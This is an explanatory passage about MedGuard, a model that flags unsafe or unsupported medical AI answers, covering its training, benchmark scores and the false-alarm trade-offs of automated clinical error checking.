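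### Medical knowledge in the checker

Some errors are hard to catch by comparing words and numbers. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's LingSante project, gives the example of an answer recommending a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. The answer cites a real American guideline, but that guideline excludes patients with levels above 190. The treatment may well be right, but the cited evidence doesn't support it for this patient. To catch this error, a checker has to find the guideline, read its limits and apply them to the patient.

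MedGuard, a medical model trained for such checks, reads an answer and its context, labels the answer safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. Its developers first fine-tuned it on examples written by several specialised teacher models. They then had it write its own judgements and used the teachers' feedback to correct them. With retrieval available, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 73.9% accuracy across MedHallu and the part of Med-HALT where the right choice is "none of the above".

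Its average F1 score on the developers' own benchmark was 82.3% for the version with 4 billion weights, 82.4% for 9 billion and 87.4% for 27 billion. These scores cover much more than unsupported claims, including breaches of privacy and advice beyond a system's permitted role. The same list of risks guided both the training data and the benchmark, so the scores may be lower on risks that the list omits.

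MedGuard labels an answer unsafe if the available information isn't enough to resolve an important safety concern. That is reasonable for a dangerous drug but will produce more false alarms. Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Shin and colleagues' citation checker caught 96.8% of bad references and correctly passed 98.6% of good ones. If a checker of clinical notes were as accurate and reviewed 10,000 sentences with Asgari and colleagues' hallucination rate of 1.47%, it would catch 142 of the 147 hallucinations but also flag 138 sound sentences, so almost half of its warnings would be wrong.

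If software deleted everything the checker flagged, those false alarms would become omissions. Having a doctor review the flagged sentences avoids this but takes time. Such a review would be most useful for errors doctors tend to miss, such as the wrongly expanded abbreviations in the paediatric trial.
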